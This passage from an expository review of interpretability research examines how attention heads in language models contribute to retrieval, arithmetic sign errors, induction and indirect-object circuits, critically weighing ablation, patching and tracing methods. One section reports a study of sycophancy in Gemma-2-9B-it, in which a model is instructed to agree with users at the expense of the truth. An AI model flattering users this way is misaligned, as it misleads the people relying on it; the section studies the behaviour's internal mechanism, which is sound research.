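where $u_y$ is the vector that the model's final matrix uses to score *y*. LOCOS then adds up these contributions over the needle and subtracts the contribution that a stretch of ordinary text of the same length would make:

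$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

Here *n* is the length of the needle and *N* is the length of the whole text. The subtraction excludes heads that favour the answer whichever part of the text they attend to, for instance because the answer is a common word.

To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues ablated the top heads and gave the models 800 new questions from NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share few words with the needle. The table gives Qwen3-8B's ROUGE-L scores, which measure overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The intact model scored 0.401.

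| How the heads were ranked | 5 heads ablated | 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Wu and colleagues' rule, on literal questions | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Wu and colleagues' rule, on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, however many were removed. Ablating the targeted heads, about 4 per cent of the 1,152 in Qwen3-8B, wiped out the model's ability to answer these questions. It could still name the country a city belongs to, answer questions about famous people and add two numbers, none of which requires finding anything in a text. But its score fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where each answer combines facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where the model has to track objects through a long story.

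Gema and colleagues tested whether the result was circular, since removing heads chosen for raising the answer's score will lower that score. They ablated other heads that also contributed strongly to the answer, but mostly from positions outside the needle, and performance hardly changed.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from measuring what the heads write. Gema and colleagues also tested a version of LOCOS that uses only attention weights but still compares the needle with the rest of the text. Ablating the 50 heads it ranked highest in Qwen3-8B lowered the NoLiMa score to 0.148, so more than half of the improvement over Wu and colleagues' rule came from the better comparison and the rest from the OV circuit. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating the attention-only version's top 20 heads did more damage than ablating LOCOS's top 20, with scores of 0.118 and 0.369 respectively. LOCOS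 was more reliable across the six models tested, but attention weights contain more information about retrieval than the comparison with Wu and colleagues' rule suggests.

Gema and colleagues ablated only each head's query, replacing it with an average query and leaving its keys, values and output matrix unchanged. An ablated head therefore still attends to tokens and produces output, but what it attends to no longer depends on the current token. The experiment shows that the model needs these heads to respond to the question being asked.

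### More attention with little effect

If attention to a word measured the word's influence, raising that attention should change the model's predictions. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this with function words, among which they counted articles, prepositions and punctuation. They suspected that these words relay information across a clause, since almost every position in ordinary English prose is close to a function word. They added a fixed amount, up to 2, to the attention score of every function word in every head, and measured how well the models retained context over distances of up to about 100 tokens.

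At the largest setting, attention to function words rose by 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B and by 24 per cent in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The effects on behaviour were small or inconsistent:

| Model | Effect of more attention to function words |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement at any distance |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement at any distance |
| OPT-1.3B | Gain of 1.6 points on average at 10 to 30 tokens, loss of 0.3 points at 40 to 90 |
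| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Loss of up to 5 points |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of the information in their residual stream vectors, and that giving them more attention adds nothing. In another experiment that supports this, they inserted commas at places resembling clause boundaries, which creates new positions where the model can gather information. At a distance of 80 tokens in GPT-2, the commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, while random content words lowered it by 0.029. The random words went into random places, however, so some of the difference may come from placement.

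The evidence against attention is weaker than it looks. Dangal and Shakya list several of the limits themselves. They confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, not at the longer distances where they report no effect. The loss in LLaMA-3.2-3B is based on two runs. All the models are small, and none was trained to follow instructions. The redirection may also have been weaker than intended. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so attention to function words should have grown by much more than 24 per cent unless they already had most of the weight. Because the redirection affected every head at once, gains from some heads could have cancelled losses from others.

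Dangal and Shakya's final argument doesn't hold up. They measured how fast average attention falls with distance in each model, and how often the model picked the right name out of four mentioned earlier in the text. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 92 per cent in GPT-2, 90 per cent in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82 per cent in OPT-1.3B, while the success rates were 10, 58.5 and 84 per cent. The models whose attention fell less were more successful, yet Dangal and Shakya describe the difference between LLaMA and OPT as the opposite of what the fall in attention would predict. Three models that differ in many other ways cannot establish a link, but these figures are no evidence against one.

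Maka and colleagues ran a sharper test by redirecting individual heads in models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The models were translating words that depend on an earlier sentence, such as a pronoun whose gender in German depends on what it refers to. Forcing certain heads to attend to the relevant earlier word made the models choose the right translation more often, and some of these heads helped with several unrelated kinds of ambiguity. But the heads that attended most to a relation between words by default were not necessarily the ones that mattered for it. Maka and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that several heads can do the same job and the model does not need them all. Redirecting the right heads can therefore change behaviour, but average attention weights are a poor way to find those heads.

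### Errors and flattery without a responsible head

For some behaviours, researchers have looked for a responsible head and failed to find one. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied a common mathematical mistake in which a model writes a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, but does the rest of the calculation correctly. They collected these errors from five open models of 14 to 72 billion parameters, on matrix determinants and integration by parts. They then replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and measured how far the logit of that sign exceeded the logit of the correct one. Logits are the scores that the model turns into probabilities.

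Switching off candidate heads one at a time reduced the wrong sign's lead by at most 0.46 logits, which changes the odds between the two signs by a factor of 1.6. In Phi-4, the median lead on determinant errors was 17.8 logits, or odds of more than 50 million to one. Feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of the network were the main source of the push towards the wrong sign. Single blocks also had little effect on the lead, except at the end of Llama-3.3-70B. But when Agarwal and colleagues removed the direction that encodes the sign from five blocks at once, the lead in Llama-3.3-70B fell by 4.25 logits on determinants and 7.09 on integrals, more than for any of 40 comparable random sets of five.

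They infer that attention does not carry the error. Removing single heads doesn't quite establish this, because their own results show that single removals can miss components that work together. Several heads might each push towards the wrong sign too weakly to notice. A stronger test changed the feed-forward blocks and removed some attention at the same time. This lowered the lead in all five models, but it cannot show how much of the effect was due to the heads.

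Agarwal and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by subtracting the sign direction from the residual stream. In Llama-3.3-70B, this reversed 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in new integration problems. But on determinants it also spoiled 131 of 138 correct minus signs, so the direction represents the minus sign rather than the mistake. Patching in vectors from correct solutions repaired almost no errors, while patching vectors from errors into Mistral-Small's correct solutions broke 79 of 107. Someone who ran only the second patching experiment might have concluded that the patched layers contain the cause of the error.

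*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), a study of sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, found a similar gap between what a model represents and what its behaviour depends on. The study gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure, with instructions that made it agree in a warm, approval-seeking or conflict-avoiding style. The three styles produced similar text, but from layer 14 on, a simple classifier could tell them apart perfectly from the model's internal vectors.

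Jain and colleagues then ablated each of the 96 heads in six layers. They found 26 heads whose removal disrupted the warm style more than the other two, and none that were specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. Even for the warm style, removing all the most important heads together caused less than 5 per cent of the disruption that the layer as a whole could cause. Removing a few directions from the residual stream of a sycophantic run also had little effect, changing less than 7 per cent of the output on their measure, although adding such directions to a neutral run recovered 98 per cent of the shift towards approval-seeking. The directions are enough to produce the behaviour, but the model doesn't depend on them. These figures come from one model, and heads in the untested layers could matter more.

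### Redundancy and self-repair

Removing one head may have little effect because the head is useless, or because of redundancy or self-repair. With redundancy, several heads already supply the same information, and the answer stays the same as long as enough of them remain. With self-repair, a later component changes its output in response to the removal. The best-known example of self-repair is in GPT-2 Small, where name mover heads copy "Mary" in sentences such as the one about the mango. When the main name movers are missing, some later heads, called backup name movers, contribute more to the answer.

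An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a head adds 3 logits to the correct answer and a later head adds 0.5. When a researcher switches off the first head and lets the rest of the model run, the later head adds 3 instead, so the total falls by only 0.5. Subtracting the first head's contribution from the final sum, with everything else frozen, would give a fall of 3. The difference of 2.5 is the self-repair. Both figures are correct. The fall of 3 measures what the head contributed in the original run, which was most of the evidence for the answer, while the fall of 0.5 measures how much the model loses without it.

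Heads can also depend on one another. In Gemma-2-9B-it, Jain and colleagues found that removing two particular heads in layer 22 together did considerably more damage than removing either alone. They also found pairs in which removing the second head added little damage.

Removing heads in groups can reveal effects that removing single heads misses, but there are too many groups to try. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. Researchers therefore rank single heads using a score that takes little computation and ablate the highest-ranked ones together, as Gema and colleagues did. Maka and colleagues rank them with gradients, which cut computation by more than 96 per cent. Their ranking was useful but far from perfect, with an average precision of 0.45 to 0.68 in finding the cases where forcing attention improved the translation. A score of 1 would mean that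 every helpful case came first. A ranking of single heads can also miss groups that matter together but whose members matter little alone.

Patching shows that the importance of a group of heads is only loosely related to the importance of each head in it. When Gema and colleagues ranked the heads of Qwen3-8B by patching them individually, only two of the top ten were also in the LOCOS top ten. They recommend treating the heads on the LOCOS list as a group that matters collectively, rather than as heads that each contribute individually.

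### Heads replaced by short programs

Ablation shows whether a model depends on a head, but not whether anyone understands what the head does. A stricter test is to replace the head with a description of what it supposedly does and see whether the model still works. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) did this with short Python programs in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They showed another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, each head's strongest attention weights on simple children's stories and had it write a program that computes an attention map from the text alone. The 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about 150 dollars in total.

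They scored a program by the overlap between its map $\hat A$ and the real map *A*:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

In the three-token example, the row for "sat" has weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A program that puts all the weight on "The" scores 0.67/1.33, or 0.50. With the best available program for each head, the average score was 0.69 in GPT-2, 0.74 in TinyLlama-1.1B and 0.79 in Llama-3B. BERT's heads were harder to reproduce.

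A high score is less impressive when a head mostly attends to a sink. If a head gives the first token 90 per cent of its weight, a program that attends only to the first token scores 0.82, above the average even in Llama-3B. That program describes the head accurately when it is idle but omits what it does the rest of the time. Hayes and colleagues found that such programs were the best match for a substantial share of GPT-2's heads.

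The replacement test is more informative, because any behaviour missing from the replacement can harm the model's predictions. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with programs, starting with the best matches, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised it by as little as 16 per cent on average. When they used programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. So the model depends on these heads having roughly the right attention pattern, or at least not a badly wrong one.

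The most important comparison is with removing the heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs worked better than removing them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or removed, and Hayes and colleagues suspect that these were mostly heads with nearly all their weight on sinks. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the two methods gave nearly the same results until they had been applied to about half of the heads in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Good benchmark results after replacing those heads are therefore no evidence that the programs captured anything, since they are equally consistent with the pruning results of 2019.

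The programs are also limited as explanations of individual heads. For 95.8 per cent of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent in TinyLlama, the best match was a program written for a different head. Because the library holds hundreds of programs, a close fit may reflect its size as well as the head's real rule. Each program also replaces only the attention pattern and keeps the head's own values and output matrix, so even a perfect program would explain the QK circuit but not what the head writes.

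### The choice of random heads

Removing 50 heads might damage any model, so researchers compare their chosen heads with randomly chosen ones. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) examined how the choice of random heads can determine the result, in models that read images as well as text. Other researchers had picked out heads that attend to the part of an image a question is about, and supported their claims by redirecting or masking those heads. Both of the recent studies that Kadir and Sonntag discuss used only one random set for comparison.

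Kadir and Sonntag built twelve sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, varying the type of question, the images and the tokens whose attention they measured. These choices strongly affected which heads were selected. When they changed the tokens, for example from the last token of the prompt to those of the question, typically only 49 of the 100 heads stayed in the set. By comparison, sets built from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads.

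They then tested every set in two ways. In the redirection test, they forced the heads to attend to one of four pictures and measured how much more probable the correct answer was when they chose the right picture instead of a wrong one. In the masking test, they stopped the heads from attending to the image and measured the loss. For one set, found with questions such as "Find the truck" and attention from the words of the question, the results were:

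| Test | Chosen heads | Random heads from the same layers (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting attention | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| Masking the image | 0.126 | −0.001 |

None of the twelve sets did significantly better on the redirection test than random heads from the same layers. Forcing any 100 heads in suitable layers to attend to one picture seems to push the answer towards it, so the test would have looked like a success without the random heads for comparison. Masking did distinguish some of the sets from random heads. Masking the set in the table, for example, did more damage than masking any of 250 random sets.

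A single random set is nearly worthless as a control. The scores of individual random sets in the redirection test ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a researcher who drew only one could have found the chosen heads far better than chance or far worse. The arithmetic of the significance test leads to the same conclusion. If *b* of *R* random sets score at least as high as the chosen heads, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

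With one random set, *p* cannot fall below 0.5. With 20 sets it can fall to 0.048, and with 250 to 0.004. Kadir and Sonntag don't always meet their own standard. On a further group of tasks, they report that random heads produced 73 per cent of the chosen heads' redirection effect, but they drew only one random set.

Random heads also need to come from the same layers as the chosen ones, because removing heads near the start or end of a network may do more damage regardless of their function. Gema and colleagues drew their random heads uniformly from the whole model, although LOCOS mostly selects late heads in the Qwen3 models. Their other controls make it unlikely that depth alone explains a fall from 0.401 to zero, but random heads from the same layers would have tested this directly.

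### How far a few heads matter most

Most of the models in these experiments have hundreds of heads. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that how widely a task is spread across a model's heads depends more on the type of attention than on the model's size. He compared the Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. He tested them on the Mary and John task, on continuing a repeated sequence (the job of induction heads) and on recalling facts such as the capital of France. For each task, he removed heads in order of importance until the model had lost 80 per cent of its performance.

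| Model | Mary and John | Repeated sequence | Facts each model knows | Facts all models in the family know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest Pythia model could not do the repetition task. The two families differ strikingly, and the numbers do not rise steadily with size within either one, but a single removal means something different in each family. Venkatesh notes that removing a shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it, which is six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the other two Qwen2.5 models. Counted that way, a single removal in Qwen2.5 affects more heads than the two to five that Pythia needed on the task with Mary and John. Six removals in Qwen2.5-7B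 could affect up to 42 heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. Qwen2.5 still looks clearly more concentrated only on facts, and even there Pythia-6.9B is an exception on the facts it knows.

It is also doubtful that the single bottleneck is specific to these tasks. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, it was in the first layer both for facts and for the task with Mary and John. One removal there disrupts half of the layer's heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a quarter in Qwen2.5-7B, which could easily harm everything the later layers do. Venkatesh's control, removing a random head from a middle layer, does not rule this out. Measuring ordinary text prediction after the same first-layer removal would help. The paper also gives inconsistent numbers of removals needed for facts in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, one in the table and eight in a passage of the text.

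Venkatesh accepts that the two families differ in their training data, tokenisers and training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of grouped queries. The prompts for factual questions also differed. The patching study of multilingual models described earlier, which measured heads one by one, gives the idea some independent support, because the two models with the steeper hierarchy, Aya-Expanse and Llama 3, use grouped queries and mGPT does not. But that study covers only three models, and a fair test would require training two models that differ only in whether they use grouped queries.

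How far importance is concentrated in a few heads therefore depends at least as much on the task as on the model. Finding an answer in a long text comes closest to depending on only a few heads. In Qwen3-8B, 4 per cent of heads were indispensable for it and largely irrelevant to arithmetic and remembered facts. That result is for the heads as a group, and LOCOS and patching disagree about which of them matter most. The heads tested in Gemma-2-9B-it included no comparable group for sycophancy, and sign errors seem to depend more on feed-forward blocks than on any head. Many heads make little difference to standard benchmarks, but those benchmarks cover only a small part of what a model can do. A ranking of heads by importance applies to one task and one way of interfering with them, and nobody has shown that the same heads would rank highest in general.

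## How heads build on one another across layers

Heads form a hierarchy by composition when a head in a later layer uses what a head in an earlier layer wrote. This can't happen before the second layer, because heads in the first layer can read only the tokens and their positions. Ranking heads by importance doesn't show which heads supply information to which.

### Three kinds of composition

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, according to whether the earlier head's output enters the later head's query, key or value. Suppose the token vectors at positions *i* and *j* are $e_i$ and $e_j$, and an earlier head has added $o_i$ and $o_j$ to them. The later head's score for attending from *i* to *j*, before scaling, then splits into four terms:

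$$(e_i+o_i)\,\Omega\,(e_j+o_j)^{\top} = e_i\Omega e_j^{\top} + o_i\Omega e_j^{\top} + e_i\Omega o_j^{\top} + o_i\Omega o_j^{\top}, \qquad \Omega = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

The term $e_i\Omega e_j^{\top}$ involves no composition. The term $o_i\Omega e_j^{\top}$ is query composition, in which the earlier head changes the query at position *i*. The term $e_i\Omega o_j^{\top}$ is key composition, in which the earlier head changes the key at position *j*. The last term requires both.

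Value composition does not change the later head's attention scores. The later head copies $(e_j+o_j)W_VW_O$ from position *j*, so it also passes on what the earlier head brought there. If the earlier head at *j* gives a weight of 0.5 to some position *k*, and the later head at *i* gives 0.8 to *j*, the pair moves information from *k* to *i* with an effective weight of 0.4. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Attention rollout multiplies weights in the same way, so it attributes nothing to an earlier head that only changed where a later head attends.

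### The induction circuit, token by token

The best-known example of composition is the induction circuit, which needs only two heads in different layers. Given the text "A B C A", where each letter stands for any token, the circuit predicts "B" because "B" followed "A" the last time.

The first of the two heads is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the preceding token and writes that token's identity into the stream.

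| Position | Token | The previous-token head attends to | The stream then holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A (nothing comes before it) | "A" |
| 2 | B | A | "B", "follows A" |
| 3 | C | B | "C", "follows B" |
| 4 | A | C | "A", "follows C" |

The induction head is in a later layer and acts at position 4. Its query comes from the token "A" and matches keys that contain "follows A". Only position 2 has such a key, so the head attends there. Its OV circuit then copies the token "B", which raises the score of "B" as the next token.

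The previous-token head's map shows a stripe next to the diagonal, whatever the text. In the induction head's map, the row for the second "A" has a bright cell at "B". Neither map shows the label "follows A", which connects the two heads. The induction head attends to "B" because that token came after the first "A", but a reader who saw only the second map might conclude that the head was selecting "B" for its own identity.

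Suppose the matching position, position 2, scores 6 and the other three score 0. Position 2 then gets 403/406 of the weight, or 0.99. If a researcher removes the previous-token head's output from the induction head's keys, all four positions score 0 and each gets 0.25. The induction head loses its attention pattern even though its own matrices haven't changed. Removing the output in this way tests for key composition, and an attention map can't replace that test.

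A one-layer model cannot build this circuit, because its key at "B" contains nothing about the preceding token. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues showed that two-layer attention-only models develop it. The circuit works on random tokens as well as on words, so researchers usually identify induction heads by repeating a random sequence in the input and checking which heads attend to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence.

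### How induction heads use wider context

A basic induction head can predict the wrong token when the current token has had several different successors. Suppose two chunks, *a b c* and *c b a*, are repeated in random order. After *b*, the next token is *c* if *a* came before *b*, and *a* if *c* came before it. A head that attends equally to everything that has followed *b* does not distinguish these cases.

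In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built long sequences of this kind. They drew eight random tokens from a model's vocabulary, arranged them in four different orders, and repeated each ordering eight times, shuffling the repeats to make a sequence of 256 tokens. In a harder version, they arranged four-token chunks into four larger chunks, for 512 tokens. The step from one small chunk to the next can then be predicted only from the larger chunk around it.

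Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the prompt alone. Some induction heads in later layers gradually began to attend to successors from the right chunk, while others, in earlier layers, never did. When Saanum and colleagues zeroed all the induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance and the largest lost most of its accuracy. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

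They propose that chains of previous-token heads supply the wider context. One such head moves *a* to the position of *b*. A second, in a later layer, can then move both *b* and the record of *a* one position further. This is value composition, and each additional head can extend the record by one token. All the heads in the chain could have the same attention map, a stripe next to the diagonal, while carrying different amounts of context. The induction head needs this record for both its query, which must specify "*b* preceded by *a*", and its key at the earlier *c*, which must show that *a* and then *b* came just before *c*.

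Some of the evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a head's output. For several heads, a probe could classify with more than 90 per cent accuracy whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one. For larger chunks, accuracy was lower, but it improved with model size and peaked in later layers. The later peak fits a mechanism that builds large chunks out of small ones.

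A more specific test used head 13.4 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model (layer 13, head 4, both counted from zero), which always attends to the previous token. When the researchers switched it off, induction head 14.3 in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right chunk. So head 13.4 evidently passes on more than one token's identity, which still reaches head 14.3 by another route. Switching off every head whose output revealed the chunk with at least 85 per cent accuracy also made the models' predictions much worse. Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 0.6B gave similar results.

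Saanum and colleagues call this "a complete mechanistic account", which overstates it. They did not trace what head 13.4 received from earlier previous-token heads, so they inferred the chain from the ablations. Head 13.4's output also passes through its layer's feed-forward block before it reaches head 14.3, so zeroing the head also changes what that block computes.

The test on ordinary language is weaker evidence for a chain that matches preceding tokens than it seems. In one prompt, the writer has visited San Antonio and seen the Alamo, and has also visited San Francisco. At the last "San" in "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San", an adaptive induction head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", and this preference held across 32 prompts. But the words just before that "San" do not match those before "San Antonio", so the head must be using the meaning of "Alamo"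 or something else further back, which such a chain would not explain.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced a longer circuit in GPT-2 Small. It completes sentences like the earlier one about the mango, "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to". They used patching along particular paths between heads, and assigned 26 of the model's 144 heads to groups by what they do. The main groups act in roughly this order:

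| Heads | Act at | Attend to | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | First "John" | "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | This name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | The same signal, by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | "to" | Second "John" | Avoid this name (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover heads | "to" | "Mary" | "Mary" |

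All three kinds of composition occur in this circuit. The induction heads find "went" by key composition with the previous-token heads, as in "A B C A". The S-inhibition heads use value composition to copy the repetition signal from the second "John" to the final "to". Their output then enters the queries of the name mover heads, which is query composition, and makes those heads attend less to "John".

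A name mover head tends to copy names in general. Its map shows a large weight from "to" to "Mary", as the map of a head that recognises recipients would, but according to this explanation the weight is large because the query discourages attention to "John". The full explanation also has to include the backup name movers described earlier and negative name movers, which lower the score of the right answer.

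Wang and colleagues found this circuit by averaging over many sentences, so their diagram shows the typical case. Researchers who later traced single sentences, in work described below, found that GPT-2 Small reaches "Mary" in different ways depending on which name comes first.

### How small a circuit can do the same task

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) examines how much circuitry a model needs for the task when it learns nothing else. Adhikari reduces each sentence to a start marker, two names, a repeat of one name, and a marker that prompts the answer. Six names give only 60 possible sequences. The models have no feed-forward blocks, and their residual stream has eight dimensions.

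A single head narrowed the answer down to the two names but gave each a probability of about 0.5. Two heads in one layer solved every case. One head's output points mostly in the direction "right name plus wrong name", and the other's points mostly in the direction "right name minus wrong name". When the two outputs are added in the residual stream, the wrong name roughly cancels. The heads work in parallel, so this solution involves no composition.

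Adhikari reports that the second head shifts its attention towards whichever of the first two names is not repeated. His averaged maps show this shift, but the head cannot be comparing the names. In a one-layer model, the score of each name depends only on that name, its position and the final marker. For a given pair of names in a given order, the ratio between their weights must therefore be the same whichever one is repeated. The name in third place can change those two weights only by taking more or less of the total attention, which scales both equally. The shift in the maps must come from averaging over different names. A simpler account of the model's solution is that one head adds both names and the other subtracts the name in third place.

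A model with two layers and one head in each used composition. Adhikari removed the first head's output from the second head's query, key and value, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100 per cent for the query, 93 per cent for the value and 27 per cent for the key. A model that had only lost information could still guess between the two names and be right half the time. Removing query composition left almost no answers right, so it must have made the second head systematically wrong. The figures may therefore exaggerate how much information each path carries.

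Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be needlessly complex because those models have to learn many tasks at once. His experiment cannot show this, because GPT-2 Small has to find the names in sentences of varying length and wording, while the small models' inputs always have them in the same three positions. Every training step also included all 60 sequences, so there were no unseen cases to test the small models on. The experiment does show that the task can be done without several layers or feed-forward blocks when the positions are fixed.

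### Tracing links from the signals heads share

Patching can find links between heads, but it takes many runs, usually needs a second set of sentences for comparison, and can trigger self-repair. Researchers can instead read the links from a single run, but most earlier heads write at least a little into the directions that a later head's queries and keys can read, so a naive search connects almost every earlier head to every later one.

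Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, filter out most of these connections with the singular value decomposition of the later head's QK matrix. This splits the matrix into simple pieces, each of which pairs a direction $u_k$ at the attending position with a direction $v_k$ at the position being read. In GPT-2 Small, each head has 64 pieces, and the score is the sum of their contributions:

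$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} (x_i u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^{\top} x_j^{\top})$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the piece. Franco and Crovella hypothesise that when a head performs a particular task, a few pieces supply nearly all of the score. They discard the largest set of pieces whose contributions add up to zero or less. If the contributions were 6, 4, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, for example, the last four would cancel and the first two would remain. In practice 20 or fewer usually remained, and often only two or three.

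Franco and Crovella then measured how much each earlier head wrote in the remaining directions. On 256 sentences like the Mary and John example, this generally picked out a small set of earlier heads, including those already known to work with the later head. They also report that interfering with the links they found affected how well the model did the task. Their analysis left out the feed-forward blocks and all attention to the first token.

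In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) present ACC++, a refined method that does include feed-forward blocks as sources of signals. It treats every combination of an earlier component and a direction as a separate candidate signal and estimates how much each contributes to the attention weight after the softmax. It then removes the largest contributors until the weight falls below a threshold, and counts the removed signals as links. For their sentences, the threshold was 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head could read, or about 0.17 for 15 tokens. The method traces these links backwards from the components that directly raise the answer's score until no links are left.

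The table compares ACC++ with its 2025 predecessor, ACC, on the Mary and John task. The last column gives the share of signals for which a language model could write a description that passed a statistical test.

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Links, ACC | Links, ACC++ | Signals with a passing description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
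| Gemma 2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

Tracing one sentence took 5 to 10 seconds on ordinary processors for the two small models, and about a minute on a data-centre graphics processor for Gemma 2 2B. Describing about 51,000 signals took five days on four graphics processors.

A second language model judged whether each description fitted passages in which the signal was strong and passages chosen at random. A description passed if it fitted the strong passages significantly more often, so it could pass without being a good description. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70 for GPT-2 Small and 0.60 for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

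### What the traces changed in the indirect-object circuit

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for 3,000 sentences with 15 different wordings. The recipient's name came first in half the sentences and second in the other half. They grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. GPT-2 Small's circuits split cleanly by name order, Pythia-160M's split by wording, and Gemma 2 2B's followed neither division clearly.

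The split in GPT-2 Small is hard to see from a list of heads, because many heads take part in both circuits. Name mover head 9.9 is in both, but the signals that reach its query differ. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers' tool describes as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". When the recipient comes first, "second item" no longer describes the name, and the circuit relies on vaguer signals about parallel or repeated structure.

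This revises the 2023 account. "Name mover" is still a fair description of what head 9.9 writes, but no single reason explains why it attends to the right name. The labels for the signals are less certain. A language model chose the label "second item", and many of the passages that most strongly activated that signal were computer code and formulas, such as a variable ending in 2 after one ending in 1. The label fits these passages, but another might fit equally well.

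In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used largely the same components but partly different signals. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and the languages' genetic distance, though this was based on only six language pairs.

ACC++ searches for signals that affect where a head attends, so it finds query and key composition but not value composition. It can therefore miss an earlier head that only changes what a later head copies, as in the proposed chains of previous-token heads. It also does not trace what caused a feed-forward block to write a signal. Franco and colleagues report that their traces agree with circuits found by patching about as well as those from earlier methods do. Removing the traced signals reduced task performance much more than removing random ones.

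### How heads come to differ during training

Every head starts with random weights, so training must produce both the specialised heads and the links between them. Olsson and colleagues found that in models with at least two layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, at the same time as the models became sharply better at using earlier text. One-layer models showed no such change. Induction heads plausibly form suddenly because each half of the circuit is of little use without the other. An induction head has nothing to match until a previous-token head writes "follows A", and that label does not help the prediction until some later head reads it.

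Abrupt changes can also arise within a single layer, where heads cannot compose. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analyse a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each text is a set of random vectors, one of which also contains a hidden signal that the heads have to find. The model averages the heads' outputs. In one version, the signal has a constant part and a part whose sign flips from text to text.

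At first, all the heads learn the constant part together. They then stay alike for a long time before they diverge along the flipping part. In a simulation with two heads and vectors of 10,000 entries, the first stage began at a training time of about 1 and the heads separated at about 10. The reason is symmetry. Heads that have learned the same thing receive nearly the same corrections, so only the small random differences between them at the start can separate them. With *D* entries per vector, these differences are about 1/√*D* in size, and if they grow exponentially at a rate λ, they become large when

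$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\, e^{\lambda \tau} \approx 1, \qquad \text{that is, at} \quad \tau \approx \frac{\log D}{2\lambda}.$$

This agrees with the proof by Sagitova and colleagues that the waiting time grows with log *D*. Exponential growth is too small to notice for most of that time, so the change looks sudden on a chart even though it began at the start.

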